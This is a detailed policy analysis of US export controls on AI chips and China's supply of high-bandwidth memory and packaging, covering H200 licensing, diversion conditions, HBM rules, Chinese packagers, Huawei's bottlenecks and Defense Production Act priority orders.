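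Companies seem to have applied to export far more chips than the limit allowed. They asked to sell 3,444,160 H200s and MI325Xs to China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). To export all of them, Nvidia and AMD would have needed nearly 6.9 million American shipments of the two chips. But Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang said in October 2025 that the company had sold about 4 million Hopper chips of all kinds outside China. Some applications may have covered the same chips, or the companies may have expected BIS to refuse many of the applications.

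### Does "foundry capacity" include packaging?

The January rule never mentions packaging, and it mentions HBM only in a note on how to measure memory bandwidth. A node is a generation of wafer processing, so the phrase "similar node or more advanced" fits a wafer plant much better than a CoWoS line. TSMC makes silicon interposers on far older processes than those used for the dies that sit on them. BIS could have named packagers, as it did in the due diligence rule a year earlier.

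There is a reasonable argument for a broader reading. TSMC is a foundry, its CoWoS lines are part of its capacity, and the licence covers a finished accelerator that cannot exist without packaging. Elsewhere in its regulations, BIS treats assembly and packaging as part of producing a chip. The argument is weaker if an OSAT does the packaging. It is very weak for HBM, which SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make in memory plants.

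The promise not to delay American orders covers more of the supply chain, because it applies whatever the cause of the delay. Nvidia would break it if it used HBM or packaging slots for H200s sold to China and then delivered Blackwells late to an American customer because it had run out of either.

BIS does not define a normal lead time. After three years of shortage, a one-year wait may be normal, so Nvidia could quote one to an American customer without it counting as a delay. The promise also covers only the exporter's own products. If TSMC gave Nvidia a packaging slot for H200s and an American start-up had to wait, only the diversion condition could protect the start-up, and that condition may not apply to packaging.

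### Which production lines the H200 shares with newer chips

The H200 and its successors use different versions of CoWoS. In January 2025 Huang said that Hopper used CoWoS-S, that Blackwell would largely use CoWoS-L, and that Nvidia would move its CoWoS-S capacity to CoWoS-L. TSMC therefore can't switch a line from Blackwell to the H200 within a week, but it can convert the capacity over several months.

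| Input | H200 | Blackwell B200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer process | 5-nanometre family | 5-nanometre family | 3-nanometre |
| Packaging | CoWoS-S | CoWoS-L | CoWoS-L |
| Memory | Six stacks of HBM3E | Eight stacks of HBM3E | Eight stacks of HBM4 |

The H200 competes most directly with Blackwell, for wafers and HBM3E. It competes with Rubin mainly for floor space and for equipment that TSMC or the memory makers could convert. A diversion test based on wafers could therefore detect a conflict between H200s and Blackwells but miss one between H200s and Rubins in packaging.

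In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had stopped making H200s for China and moved the TSMC capacity to Vera Rubin, its platform combining Rubin accelerators and Vera processors. UDN's *美中監管僵局難解…輝達傳將台積電H200晶片產能轉用擴產Vera Rubin* cites a source who said this might bring Vera Rubin deliveries forward. Reh's *Brisante Wende bei KI-Chips* notes that Reuters could not confirm the report at first and that neither company responded immediately.

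Nvidia probably gave up some wafer and packaging orders and got others in return, because H200s and the newer chips need different wafer processes and the same machines couldn't have switched overnight. If the report is accurate, it is the best public evidence that H200s for China were using capacity that Nvidia wanted for newer chips.

Later that month, Huang said that Nvidia had orders and licences for several Chinese customers and was restarting H200 production (Tom's Hardware, *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs*, 2026). The restart is awkward for Nvidia, which has to certify that it is not diverting capacity. Nvidia could answer that Rubin's 3-nanometre wafers were the bottleneck, so extra packaging capacity would not have produced more Rubins.

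### What would prove that a slot was diverted

To prove diversion, BIS would have to show what TSMC would have made without the Chinese order. Suppose TSMC packages 10,000 H200s in May, and an American cloud company complains that its Blackwells are late. An investigator would have to show that TSMC could have set up the line for Blackwells in time, that the dies and memory were ready, and that the finished chips would have gone to users in the United States.

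The most useful evidence would be Nvidia's forecasts to TSMC before and after it began to expect Chinese sales, along with TSMC's replies. If Nvidia had cut its Blackwell request when it added H200s, the case that it had diverted capacity would be fairly strong. If it had requested H200 capacity in addition to everything else, it could truthfully say that it had diverted none of its own. Finding out whether another designer lost a slot would then require TSMC's plans, but these contain confidential information about Nvidia's competitors, and TSMC neither applies for the licence nor signs the certificate.

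The last step, establishing where a missing Blackwell would have gone, may be the hardest. Nvidia sells many accelerators through server makers to cloud companies with data centres in several countries, so the chip might have gone to Virginia or to Frankfurt. BIS can ask for records, and a false statement in a licence application can lead to penalties, so Nvidia has a reason to be careful. But BIS would struggle to show that a claim about what would otherwise have happened was false.

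The certificate also comes too late to change how packaging capacity is used. An exporter can file it any time before the chips leave the United States, and they leave about six months or more after TSMC starts the wafers and perhaps a year after the customer books the packaging. If Nvidia finds at that point that it cannot sign, it can sell the finished H200s elsewhere, but it cannot turn them into Blackwells. According to UDN, Nvidia had already made about 250,000 H200s by March 2026, so no certificate signed after that could have changed how TSMC used the capacity for those chips.

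The condition could still influence later bookings, since a company that expects trouble with its licences may order fewer chips for China. BIS could protect slots more directly by requiring exporters to report their planned Chinese and American volumes when they send forecasts to TSMC. But BIS would then have to judge plans that change several times before production begins, and a company could present almost any forecast as its honest estimate.

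### Licences, deliveries and Beijing's own limits

In November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published BIS licensing records that its chairman called the most detailed disclosure in the history of the Export Control Reform Act. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) says BIS approved more than 879,000 of the 3.4 million chips. J News Network gives the exact number as 879,868, across 21 applications.

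The table shows the approvals for the four buyers named in most accounts. The amounts requested come from Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*.

| Buyer | Chips requested | Chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | About 950,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| All buyers | 3,444,160 | 879,868 |

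J News Network also describes a single Nvidia application to sell 445,000 H200s to Tencent, which is hard to reconcile with a total request of 150,000. Nvidia may have withdrawn or replaced the application.

If all the approved chips were H200s, they would need about 30,000 CoWoS wafers, or nine days of TSMC's average output in 2026. They would also need 5.3 million stacks of HBM3E, enough for 660,000 B200s. To stay within the 50% limit, Nvidia would need to have shipped nearly 1.8 million H200s to American users. BIS may have refused or reduced applications for that reason, but published accounts of its decisions don't mention any refusal caused by a late American order.

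Approval also did not guarantee delivery. By May, about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy H200s but none had received any, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few.

By then the main obstacle was China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, which approves each purchase separately. Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by August. The United States reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000, but China required most of those chips to stay outside the mainland, largely in Hong Kong. China thus imposed its own quota, much smaller than the American one.

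China aims to push its companies towards domestic chips, but those are scarce too. According to a leaked transcript that DeepSeek has not confirmed, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said he had asked for 200,000 Huawei accelerators and received 16,000. Such shortages may explain why Beijing allowed any H200 imports.

In November, Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, a figure repeated in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. At 29 per wafer, TSMC would have used about 20,700 wafers to package them, or six days of its 2026 output. The accelerators sat in storage during a global shortage, unavailable to Chinese and American developers. The American conditions did not prevent this because they concern who else might have used the capacity, not whether the buyer can take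 delivery.

The estimate of 600,000 chips is difficult to reconcile with Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion from licensed Hopper products in China for the quarter that ended on 25 October, and Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cautions that the total may include chips other than the H200. At an assumed price of $25,000 per chip, that revenue would cover at most 96,000 H200s. Sales in the previous quarter were lower. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the stored chips as sales, or the estimate is too high.

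On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said without giving a reason that the company was no longer shipping these products to China. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) also reports that Kress expected the new remote-access rule to have no effect on total revenue, because of the backlog of demand for Vera Rubin and other advanced chips. The investment bank Jefferies expected the rule to cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year.

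If she is right, a limit on sales to China mostly changes who receives Nvidia's chips and hardly affects how many it sells. This supports the idea that quotas can free capacity for other buyers. But the next customers in Nvidia's backlog may be in Europe or the Gulf, and the January rule does not require Nvidia to divert chips from them to American companies.

### First refusal for American buyers

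The GAIN AI Act (Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act) would have required companies to offer advanced AI chips to American customers before exporting them to China or another country of concern. An exporter would also have had to certify that it had no backlog of American orders and was not giving the foreign buyer a better price. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, championed the bill, and the Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025.

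Supporters saw this as a matter of priority during a shortage. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in MeriTalk's *House Foreign Affairs Panel Plans to Soon Codify Trump AI Action Plan* that he wants American and allied companies to get the best chips first, without competing with Chinese buyers. Microsoft also backed the bill, and would probably have benefited from it as one of the largest buyers of Nvidia's chips.

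Nvidia said the bill addressed a problem that did not exist, because the company did not deprive American customers to serve others, and warned that the restrictions would reduce competition worldwide. A broader objection is that excluding Nvidia from China gives Huawei a protected home market in which to grow and improve its chips. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* considers this the strongest remaining argument for Nvidia's side.

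Nvidia's claim about American customers is hard for outsiders to test, and a right of first refusal would have made it easier to test. Under the January 2026 rule, BIS has to work out whether an American buyer would have used the capacity. With first refusal, an American buyer who wanted the chips could buy them before they were exported. If none did, the exporter would have fairly good evidence that the export deprived no American of that particular product.

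The offer would be weak because it would cover only the chip Nvidia wants to export. An American developer waiting for Rubins gains little from an offer of H200s, even if TSMC could have used some of the same packaging capacity for Rubins. The ban on exports during a backlog could have done more, depending on which orders counted. If a backlog of any advanced chip had blocked the sale, Nvidia might have been unable to export H200s at all during the shortage, but it could easily have cleared a backlog of H200s alone.

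First refusal might also have favoured the richest American companies, since start-ups, unlike large cloud companies, usually cannot accept an offer of 50,000 accelerators at short notice. If the buyer could install the chips in a data centre abroad, first refusal would not have guaranteed that they served American users.

Congress removed the provision from the final defence bill at the end of 2025, after Nvidia led a lobbying campaign that the White House supported. On 3 December 2026, Huang told a Senate committee that the highest-end chips should go to American companies. Banks replied that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his bill. Eastland writes in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Huang said he did not know its details.

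Banks now supports the AI OVERWATCH Act, which relies on prohibition and congressional oversight. An earlier version passed Mast's committee by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that this version required a licence for exports to countries of concern above one performance threshold and banned them above a higher one. Congress could also block a licence by joint resolution. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI at the time, objected that the bill would limit the president's ability to use chip exports strategically. In effect, he wanted to keep the flexibility that had produced the H200 agreement.

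The current version would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Congressional leaders have agreed to attach it to this year's defence bill, along with the Chip Security Act, on location tracking, and the MATCH Act, on chipmaking tools. Congress had not passed the package as of 4 December 2026.

The ban would free little packaging capacity in the short run, because the January rule already excludes Blackwells and Nvidia has stopped its licensed H200 sales. It would mainly prevent the administration from approving better chips for China later. Eastland's account of the three bills does not mention a right of first refusal, so American buyers would gain no new claim on the capacity that Chinese customers cannot use.

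## Controls on the memory and tools that packaging needs

A government that cannot choose TSMC's customers may still be able to decide which companies can package accelerators. Packaging them requires HBM and specialized machines, and China used to buy much of both abroad. In December 2024, BIS restricted exports of HBM and some packaging tools to China. Two years later, Chinese chipmakers are short of HBM, although they had large stocks when the controls began and now have a domestic supplier that can make small amounts.

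### How the HBM limit works

The December 2024 rule created a control-list entry, 3A090.c, for memory with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. The formula is:

memory bandwidth density = memory bandwidth in GB/s ÷ area of the package or stack in mm²

BIS chose bandwidth density over plain bandwidth because designers could otherwise have avoided the control by using more, smaller stacks. The entry covers any memory that is this fast for its size, even if it does not follow the industry's HBM standard. The table shows approximate results for typical products.

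| Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Area (mm²) | Density | Status for a Chinese buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 (gaming graphics cards) | 64 | 168 | 0.4 | Outside 3A090.c |
| HBM2 | 256 | 92 | 2.8 | Controlled, but an exception may apply |
| HBM2E | 460 | 110 | 4.2 | Controlled |
| HBM3 | 819 | 110 | 7.4 | Controlled |
| HBM3E | 1,200 | 110 | 10.9 | Controlled |

A seller needs a licence to ship controlled HBM to Macau or a D:5 country, or to a company anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of those places. BIS applies a presumption of denial to Chinese-owned buyers and a presumption of approval to others, such as an American company's plant in Suzhou. The foreign direct product rule extends these controls to HBM from South Korea. That was essential because Huawei relied on foreign HBM, most notably from Samsung, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated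 Export Controls*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

The rule's country-wide control starts at 2, not 3.3 as CSIS states. The figure of 3.3 is the upper limit for a licence exception, which in practice helps only HBM2, a type of memory from 2016. The exception is open to American exporters and to companies from Country Group A:5, which includes South Korea, although Mondaq reads it as open only to American exporters.

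To use the exception, the company that designed the final chip must buy the HBM directly, and the seller must ship it straight to the packaging site. If an American or allied company runs the site, it confirms in writing that it packaged the memory and delivered the result to the designer. Any other site must send the finished packages back to the HBM seller, who counts the stacks inside. A discrepancy of more than 1% is a red flag, and a seller that cannot explain it must report it to BIS within 60 days. Even a good packaging line might lose 2% of its output, so an honest packager could exceed 1% unless it also returns the failed packages. The finished chip must also stay below the thresholds for AI chips.

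### HBM that is already inside a chip

3A090.c does not cover HBM in the same package as a logic chip if the package's main function is processing. BIS then looks only at the whole chip's computing power. This avoids controlling an accelerator twice, but it also lets HBM3E legally reach a Chinese company inside an H200, even though a loose stack cannot.

A buyer would struggle to reuse that memory, because removing a stack from an interposer without damaging it is difficult unless the seller has deliberately made it easy. SemiAnalysis reported in April 2025 that HBM2E was reaching China in packages with a cheap logic die, held together by weak solder that melted at a low temperature, so the buyer could detach the memory and use it in an AI chip. A package like that probably fails the test of having processing as its main function, but an inspector could not easily tell from the outside.

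### Etching tools and bonding tools

To make an HBM stack, a manufacturer etches thousands of narrow holes into each memory wafer, insulates them and fills them with copper. It thins the wafer from the back until the copper shows, then stacks the dies and bonds them together. The filled holes, called through-silicon vias, carry signals and power vertically between the dies. A silicon interposer also needs vias, to connect the processor and memory on top to the substrate below.

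The Bureau of Industry and Security counted 24 new types of controlled tools in the December 2024 rule, most of them for making transistors or memory cells. The table lists the ones that matter most for packaging, and two kinds of machine that are missing from the rule's description of its new and revised entries.

| Tool or software | What it does | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Via etcher (3B001.c.4) | Etches the deep holes for the vias | Yes |
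| Reveal etcher (3B001.c.3) | Removes silicon from the back of the wafer to expose the vias | Yes |
| Packaging design software (3D992.b) | Arranges several dies in one package and simulates interference between signals | Yes |
| Thermocompression bonder | Presses and heats dies until their solder contacts join | No new entry |
| Hybrid bonder | Joins the copper pads of two dies directly, without solder | No new entry |

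The entry for via etchers covers machines that etch holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, such as 50 micrometres deep and 5 wide. It applies only if the machine also etches more than 7 micrometres a minute and varies by less than 2% across the wafer. BIS chose these values to cover tools for mass-producing advanced packages while leaving out older tools. A laboratory could make the same holes with a slower machine, but a factory would need many more of these slower machines.

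The controls omit bonders, which is a considerable gap because building an HBM stack or putting a die on an interposer requires bonding. Sales to a Chinese packager can still require a licence if the packager is on the Entity List or the seller knows of a restricted use, but no new country-wide rule covers these machines. BIS gives no reason for leaving them out. One possible reason is that packagers also use bonders for many ordinary products. Another is that the leading makers include Besi in the Netherlands, Hanmi in South Korea and ASMPT in Singapore, so an effective control would need those governments' help or another extension of American jurisdiction.

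Packagers can also avoid the etching step. In 2021, the Chinese packaging company JCET announced XDFOI, a process that connects dies through fine wiring layers without through-silicon vias. In 2023, JCET said it was mass-producing such packages of up to about 1,500 square millimetres. A control on via etchers would not stop this process, though the memory in an AI package would still need vias.

### Changes since December 2024

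In January 2025 BIS broadened its definition of advanced memory to include any die with more than 3,000 through-silicon vias, whatever the size of its memory cells. A plant that makes HBM dies on an older process therefore falls under the strict rules on supplying advanced factories. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is China's largest maker of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers. BIS had left it off the Entity List in December 2024, so these general rules mattered more for CXMT than they would have for a listed company.

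Morrison Foerster points out that the November 2026 rule on remote access does not extend its data-centre control to loose HBM, which makes sense because data centres use HBM only inside finished chips. A temporary general licence lets companies without Chinese parents send HBM to factories in China if the finished products will be used outside China and certain other countries. The licence is due to expire on 31 December 2026. If it does, these companies will need individual licences or another exception.

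In February, AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) argued that gaps in American policy on memory were still helping China catch up. Congress could close some gaps in tool controls by passing the MATCH Act.

### Stockpiles and China's own HBM

China had time to stockpile HBM before the controls began. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and others were stockpiling Samsung's HBM in expectation of controls, and that China had provided about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of that year. The limits became binding on 31 December 2024, four weeks after BIS announced them. SemiAnalysis later estimated that Huawei had collected 13 million stacks before the ban, enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910C accelerators at eight stacks each.

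Since then, Chinese chipmakers have turned to the grey market, where HBM costs several times what buyers outside China pay, according to The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*. Some HBM is therefore still reaching China, but nobody has published a good estimate of how much.

CXMT is China's main hope for a domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported in August 2026 that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. In October, Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* reported that only 20% to 30% of these chips were usable, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. Customers had received samples, and CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months. In tests, its HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older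 HBM3.

CXMT has ample wafer capacity, with three plants that can each process around 100,000 wafers a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). The Korean outlet OhmyNews reports that CXMT plans to move 20% of its DRAM capacity to HBM in 2026, which would be 60,000 wafers a month, but CXMT's prospectus lists no HBM project. CXMT also has a good reason to hesitate. Its gross margin on its main business was almost 85% in the first half of the year, and it would give up that profit on each wafer it moved to HBM, where most of the output fails.

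CXMT is also building a plant in Shanghai to stack and package HBM, due by the end of 2026. Tom's Hardware gives its capacity as about 30,000 "units" a month, and the meaning of that word makes an enormous difference:

- If a unit is a finished stack, the plant could supply 360,000 stacks a year, enough for 45,000 accelerators with eight stacks each.
- If a unit is a wafer with about 570 memory dies, the plant could assemble 2.1 million eight-die stacks a month. With a quarter of them usable, that would be enough for about 800,000 accelerators a year.

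Other Chinese projects are further behind. The chipmaker XMC has been building an HBM line for 3,000 wafers a month since early 2024 but has not confirmed any production. Huawei says it designs its own HBM and has been selling a card with it since March 2026, but has not disclosed who makes the memory. The card has 112 gigabytes of memory, less than the 128 that OhmyNews gives for the design. Huawei's faster version, for the Ascend 950DT, should reach 4 terabytes per second, compared with 4.8 for Nvidia's 2024 H200.

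### China's packaging companies

Figures on Chinese packaging capacity are much scarcer than those for TSMC. SJ Semiconductor, a former SMIC subsidiary that the United States put on the Entity List in 2020, appears to be the most important Chinese packager of AI chips. According to its 2025 prospectus, it earned about 85% of mainland China's 2024 revenue from 2.5D packaging, in which dies sit side by side on an interposer or similar structure. That share does not measure how many accelerators the company could package.

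JCET and Tongfu Microelectronics are much larger overall, but their size is a poor guide to their AI capacity because most of their packages are simpler. Tongfu said in March 2026 that it was developing advanced packages with several dies. It has reportedly also made HBM2 samples, although Tom's Hardware notes that Tongfu's filings mention only DRAM and flash memory packaging.

### Tongfu's permanent licence from AMD

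Tongfu gained much of its experience from AMD, an American company. In April 2016 AMD sold 85% of its two packaging plants, in Suzhou and in Penang, Malaysia, to affiliates of Tongfu for about $371 million and kept the other 15%. *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Wilcox, 2026), a Jamestown Foundation article, reports that China's state-backed chip fund provided around three quarters of the money. The American committee that reviews foreign takeovers did not examine the sale, and its authority to do so might have been disputed because both plants were outside the United States.

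The plants came with a licence to use AMD's packaging technology. AMD told the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2015 that the licence was non-exclusive, perpetual and irrevocable, but it did not attach the agreement. In Wilcox's translation of Tongfu's December 2016 filing to China's securities regulator, the licence is also free and non-transferable, and it would continue even if AMD sold its remaining stake. The plants may use the technology for "AMD and other customers". The two companies' descriptions agree on the main point, which makes Wilcox's account fairly convincing.

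BIS cannot take back what Tongfu's engineers already know, and a new export rule does not cancel the contract. But the licence covers only business at the Suzhou and Penang plants, and AMD describes it as limited to technology that the company used in its packaging operations at the time. Wilcox considers these processes a foundation for advanced packaging, but they did not include CoWoS, and AMD has TSMC package its MI300X accelerator. It is unclear whether the licence extends to the additional Penang plant that the joint venture announced in 2022.

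Wilcox dates American controls on packaging to 2025, when BIS published its list of approved OSATs. The via etchers and design software came under control a month earlier, in December 2024. Both could matter to Tongfu if it wants to go beyond what AMD taught it. The licence does not exempt Tongfu from export law. As a Chinese-owned company, Tongfu needs permission to receive controlled HBM even in Penang, and AMD may need permission to give it newer technology.

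The most serious concern is that Tongfu could use American methods to package Huawei's accelerators. Its 2016 filing names HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design company, as an important customer in a passage about the former AMD plants. That was three years before the United States put Huawei and HiSilicon on the Entity List. The filing is evidence of an opportunity, but Wilcox found no later filing that shows Tongfu using AMD's technology for other customers, and Tongfu has declined to tell investors whether the Penang plant packages Ascend chips.

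The United States could put Tongfu on the Entity List, but this would hurt AMD, which still depends on the plants it sold. AMD bought $1.5 billion of services from its joint venture with Tongfu in the first nine months of 2025, about 25% more than in the same period of 2024. Wilcox says no other supplier could take over that volume for AMD's main processors.

### Does memory, logic or packaging limit Huawei?

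Estimates of Huawei's output differ widely. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei was making about 300,000 910Cs that year and planned around 600,000 for 2026. SemiAnalysis put the 2025 total at about 800,000, but it counted all Ascend models.

In 2025 Huawei could rely on stockpiles of dies and HBM. The dies, which TSMC had made for Sophgo, were enough for 1 to 1.5 million 910Cs, and the HBM was enough for 1.6 million. After the stockpiles ran out, SMIC, China's leading foundry, could keep supplying new dies, but no Chinese company was making HBM in volume, so SemiAnalysis expected memory to become the bottleneck. In September 2025 it estimated that CXMT might make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, or at most half of Huawei's reported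 plan. Even that estimate now looks optimistic because CXMT has started slowly.

Chip prices in 2026 are consistent with a memory shortage. Between July and September, Huawei raised its indicated price for the 950DT by 20% to 50%, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), and three smaller chipmakers raised theirs too. People familiar with the matter blamed the cost of HBM. The price of the older 910C rose from about 90,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 110,000. High prices could also result from strong demand or a lack of dies, so they are weaker evidence of a memory shortage than a count of unused parts would be.

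According to a Chinese securities report from March 2026, cited by Wilcox, packaging and testing would set the upper limit on the supply of computing power. Packaging failures also worsen the memory shortage, because the packager usually loses the HBM along with the chip. If a quarter of 910Cs still fail during packaging, as industry sources said in early 2025, Huawei needs 10.7 million HBM stacks to produce a million working accelerators, compared with about 8.2 million at TSMC's yields.

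Memory is probably the main limit at the end of 2026, with packaging losses making it tighter. But Huawei has not published its remaining stocks of HBM, and if it has more than outsiders think, logic dies or packaging lines could be the main limit instead.

### Do the controls speed up China's own industry?

In October 2024, shortly before the HBM controls, CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* argued that American restrictions had made Chinese companies work harder to do without American technology. They could "design out" an American product by finding another supplier, or "design around" it by developing a different technology. The paper includes a chapter on packaging, which lets a company combine older dies into a more capable product, partly making up for not having the newest transistors.

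CSIS's *Designing Out U.S. Technology* gives as one example the Jasminer X4, a Chinese cryptocurrency-mining chip that uses hybrid bonding to place logic directly on top of memory. The chip shows that a Chinese company could build such a design, but not that export controls were the reason. It went on sale around the end of 2021, before the broad controls of October 2022, and mining Ethereum needed fast memory in any case.

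The evidence for substitution is stronger for tools. Chinese companies already make etching machines that meet some of the parameters BIS controls, according to ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*. Chip designers are also reducing their need for HBM. Some chips for running trained models use ordinary phone memory, and storing each of a model's parameters in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the data that the memory has to deliver.

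Supporters of the controls reply that a substitute matters only if it arrives in time and in sufficient quantity. McGuire (2025) testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee that American controls on foreign-made tools had proven effective. He wanted to suspend the exemptions for allies until their rules fully matched American ones. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* found that Japan and the Netherlands had already adopted similar controls on most of the tools in the December 2024 direct product rule, although the rule's additions included machinery critical to advanced HBM. Chinese buyers therefore had fewer alternative suppliers than if the United States had acted alone.

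The 2025 output figures do little to settle which view is right, because Huawei was still using foreign dies and memory. A high total that year mostly shows that the controls came late. The 2026 figures favour the view that the controls bought time. Almost two years after the ban, China had no volume production of HBM, and its best samples performed like a product that SK Hynix first shipped in 2022. By then, Samsung was already selling HBM4.

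CSIS's argument still has some force. CXMT began developing HBM3E as early as 2024 and might have done so without the ban, but the ban has given it customers who will pay for an expensive product with a yield of 20% to 30%. In an open market, they would probably buy from Samsung. These sales let CXMT practise at full scale, and raising its yield from 25% to 50% would double its output without any new etching machines.

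## Priority orders, subsidies and tariffs

Export controls can only keep accelerators from buyers. To direct packaging capacity towards a particular buyer or place, a government can order a supplier to serve one customer first, pay for new plants, or put tariffs on products made elsewhere. The United States has done all three to some extent. Its priority orders work quickly, but mainly within the country, where TSMC has no CoWoS line yet. Its subsidies and tariff terms encourage companies to build in Arizona, but they don't determine which customers will get the packaging capacity there.

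### How a rated order works

A rated order is one that a government requires a supplier to fill ahead of its other orders. The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the US government the power to issue them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president can use this power whenever he considers it "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense".

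Presidents have delegated this power by type of product. The Commerce Department has it for most industrial goods, including chips, and BIS runs the system day to day. BIS lets the Pentagon and a few other agencies place rated orders for programmes that a senior official has found necessary for national defence. A contractor that receives a rated order must put the same rating on its own orders for parts. A missile maker can therefore place a rated order with a chip company without any official contacting that company.

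The supplier then works through these steps:

1. It checks that the order has a rating, a delivery date, a signature and a statement that the rules apply. There are two ratings, DO and the rarer DX.
2. It accepts or rejects the order within 15 working days for DO, or 10 for DX. If it normally sells the item, it generally has to accept, and it cannot charge more than it would for a comparable ordinary order.
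3. If it cannot meet the delivery date, it offers the earliest date it can meet.
4. It delays other customers only if the rated order would otherwise be late. DX orders go before DO orders, and both go before ordinary ones.

The act also lets the president allocate materials and facilities directly, which is closer to rationing. To control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption. The statute requires this finding only for control of the general civilian market, although the Congressional Research Service presents it as a condition for any use of the priority powers.

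A Pentagon order for accelerators would easily qualify for priority. Giving a private AI developer priority would be harder, because officials would have to show that its cluster was part of a defence programme.

### What happens to the other customers

A supplier that delays other customers' orders because of a rated order has strong legal protection. Under Section 707 of the act, nobody is liable for damages that result "directly or indirectly" from complying with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. In 1976 a federal appeals court applied this section to McDonnell Douglas, which had delivered airliners late to Eastern Air Lines during the Vietnam War. The court overturned a verdict of about $25 million and also accepted that informal government requests for priority could excuse a delay.

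In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that section 707 gives a company a defence against claims but does not require the government to reimburse the company's losses. A customer whose order is displaced gets no compensation from the company or the government.

The closest precedent for losing a packaging slot comes from medicine. In December 2020 Horizon Therapeutics announced a shortage of Tepezza, its drug for thyroid eye disease, because its contract manufacturer, Catalent, had cancelled Horizon's production slots to make room for rated orders for Covid vaccines. Tepezza's sales fell from about $344 million in that quarter to about $2 million in the next. Horizon had a contract and a product that patients needed, but it could not move production to another plant in time. A small accelerator company that lost its slots at TSMC or Amkor would be in much the same position.

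### Why the order does not bind TSMC in Taiwan

Nothing in the Defense Production Act extends it to factories abroad, and American courts presume that a statute applies only at home unless Congress indicates otherwise. The direct product rule doesn't let the US direct production abroad either, because it controls what happens to a chip after TSMC has made it. BIS could send a rated order to TSMC's Arizona subsidiary, which would have to comply for the wafers made there. The packaging line in Chiayi is Taiwanese-owned and in Taiwan, and only Taiwan's limited emergency powers could force a change to its schedule.

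The Pentagon has arrangements with more than a dozen allies, including Japan and South Korea, that let each side ask the other for priority deliveries. Taiwan was not among them as of 2025. Even under these arrangements, participation by foreign companies is largely voluntary.

Giving the order to Nvidia would be easier. Nvidia is an American company that already has dies, memory and packaging slots, so it could comply by handing over the next finished accelerators and making other customers wait. An order for 50,000 accelerators would take about two days of its output, assuming 825,000 wafers a year and 9.8 accelerators per wafer. TSMC would not have to change anything. Taiwan could still block the export, and Nvidia might argue that the act does not cover chips it sells abroad to server makers.

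In April 2020 the White House used the Defense Production Act to press 3M, an American company, to import respirators from its foreign plants and stop exporting them to Canada and Latin America. 3M publicly objected to the export ban. Within days the two sides agreed that 3M would import 166.5 million respirators over three months, mostly from its plant in China, and could keep supplying its other customers. The act gave Washington a strong bargaining position with 3M, but the company also needed the Chinese government's permission to ship from its plant there.

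### The December 2026 deadline

The power to place rated orders is in force at the start of December 2026, but it expires on 11 December unless the U.S. Congress renews it. Congress moved the date from 30 September in a stopgap funding act, which President Trump signed on 2 September, according to The National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*. Congress may next pass full-year budgets, another stopgap into early 2027, or a mixture, according to The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026). Any of these could briefly extend the power again.

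A lapse in the Defense Production Act would be inconvenient but probably not disastrous for the Pentagon. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 reauthorizations since 1950 and two lapses in the past 40 years. The first lasted from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War, and the Pentagon used older statutes to keep military orders moving. The second was in October and November 2025. *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) lists the liability protection among the Act's permanent sections, so a company that obeyed an order before a lapse would still be protected.

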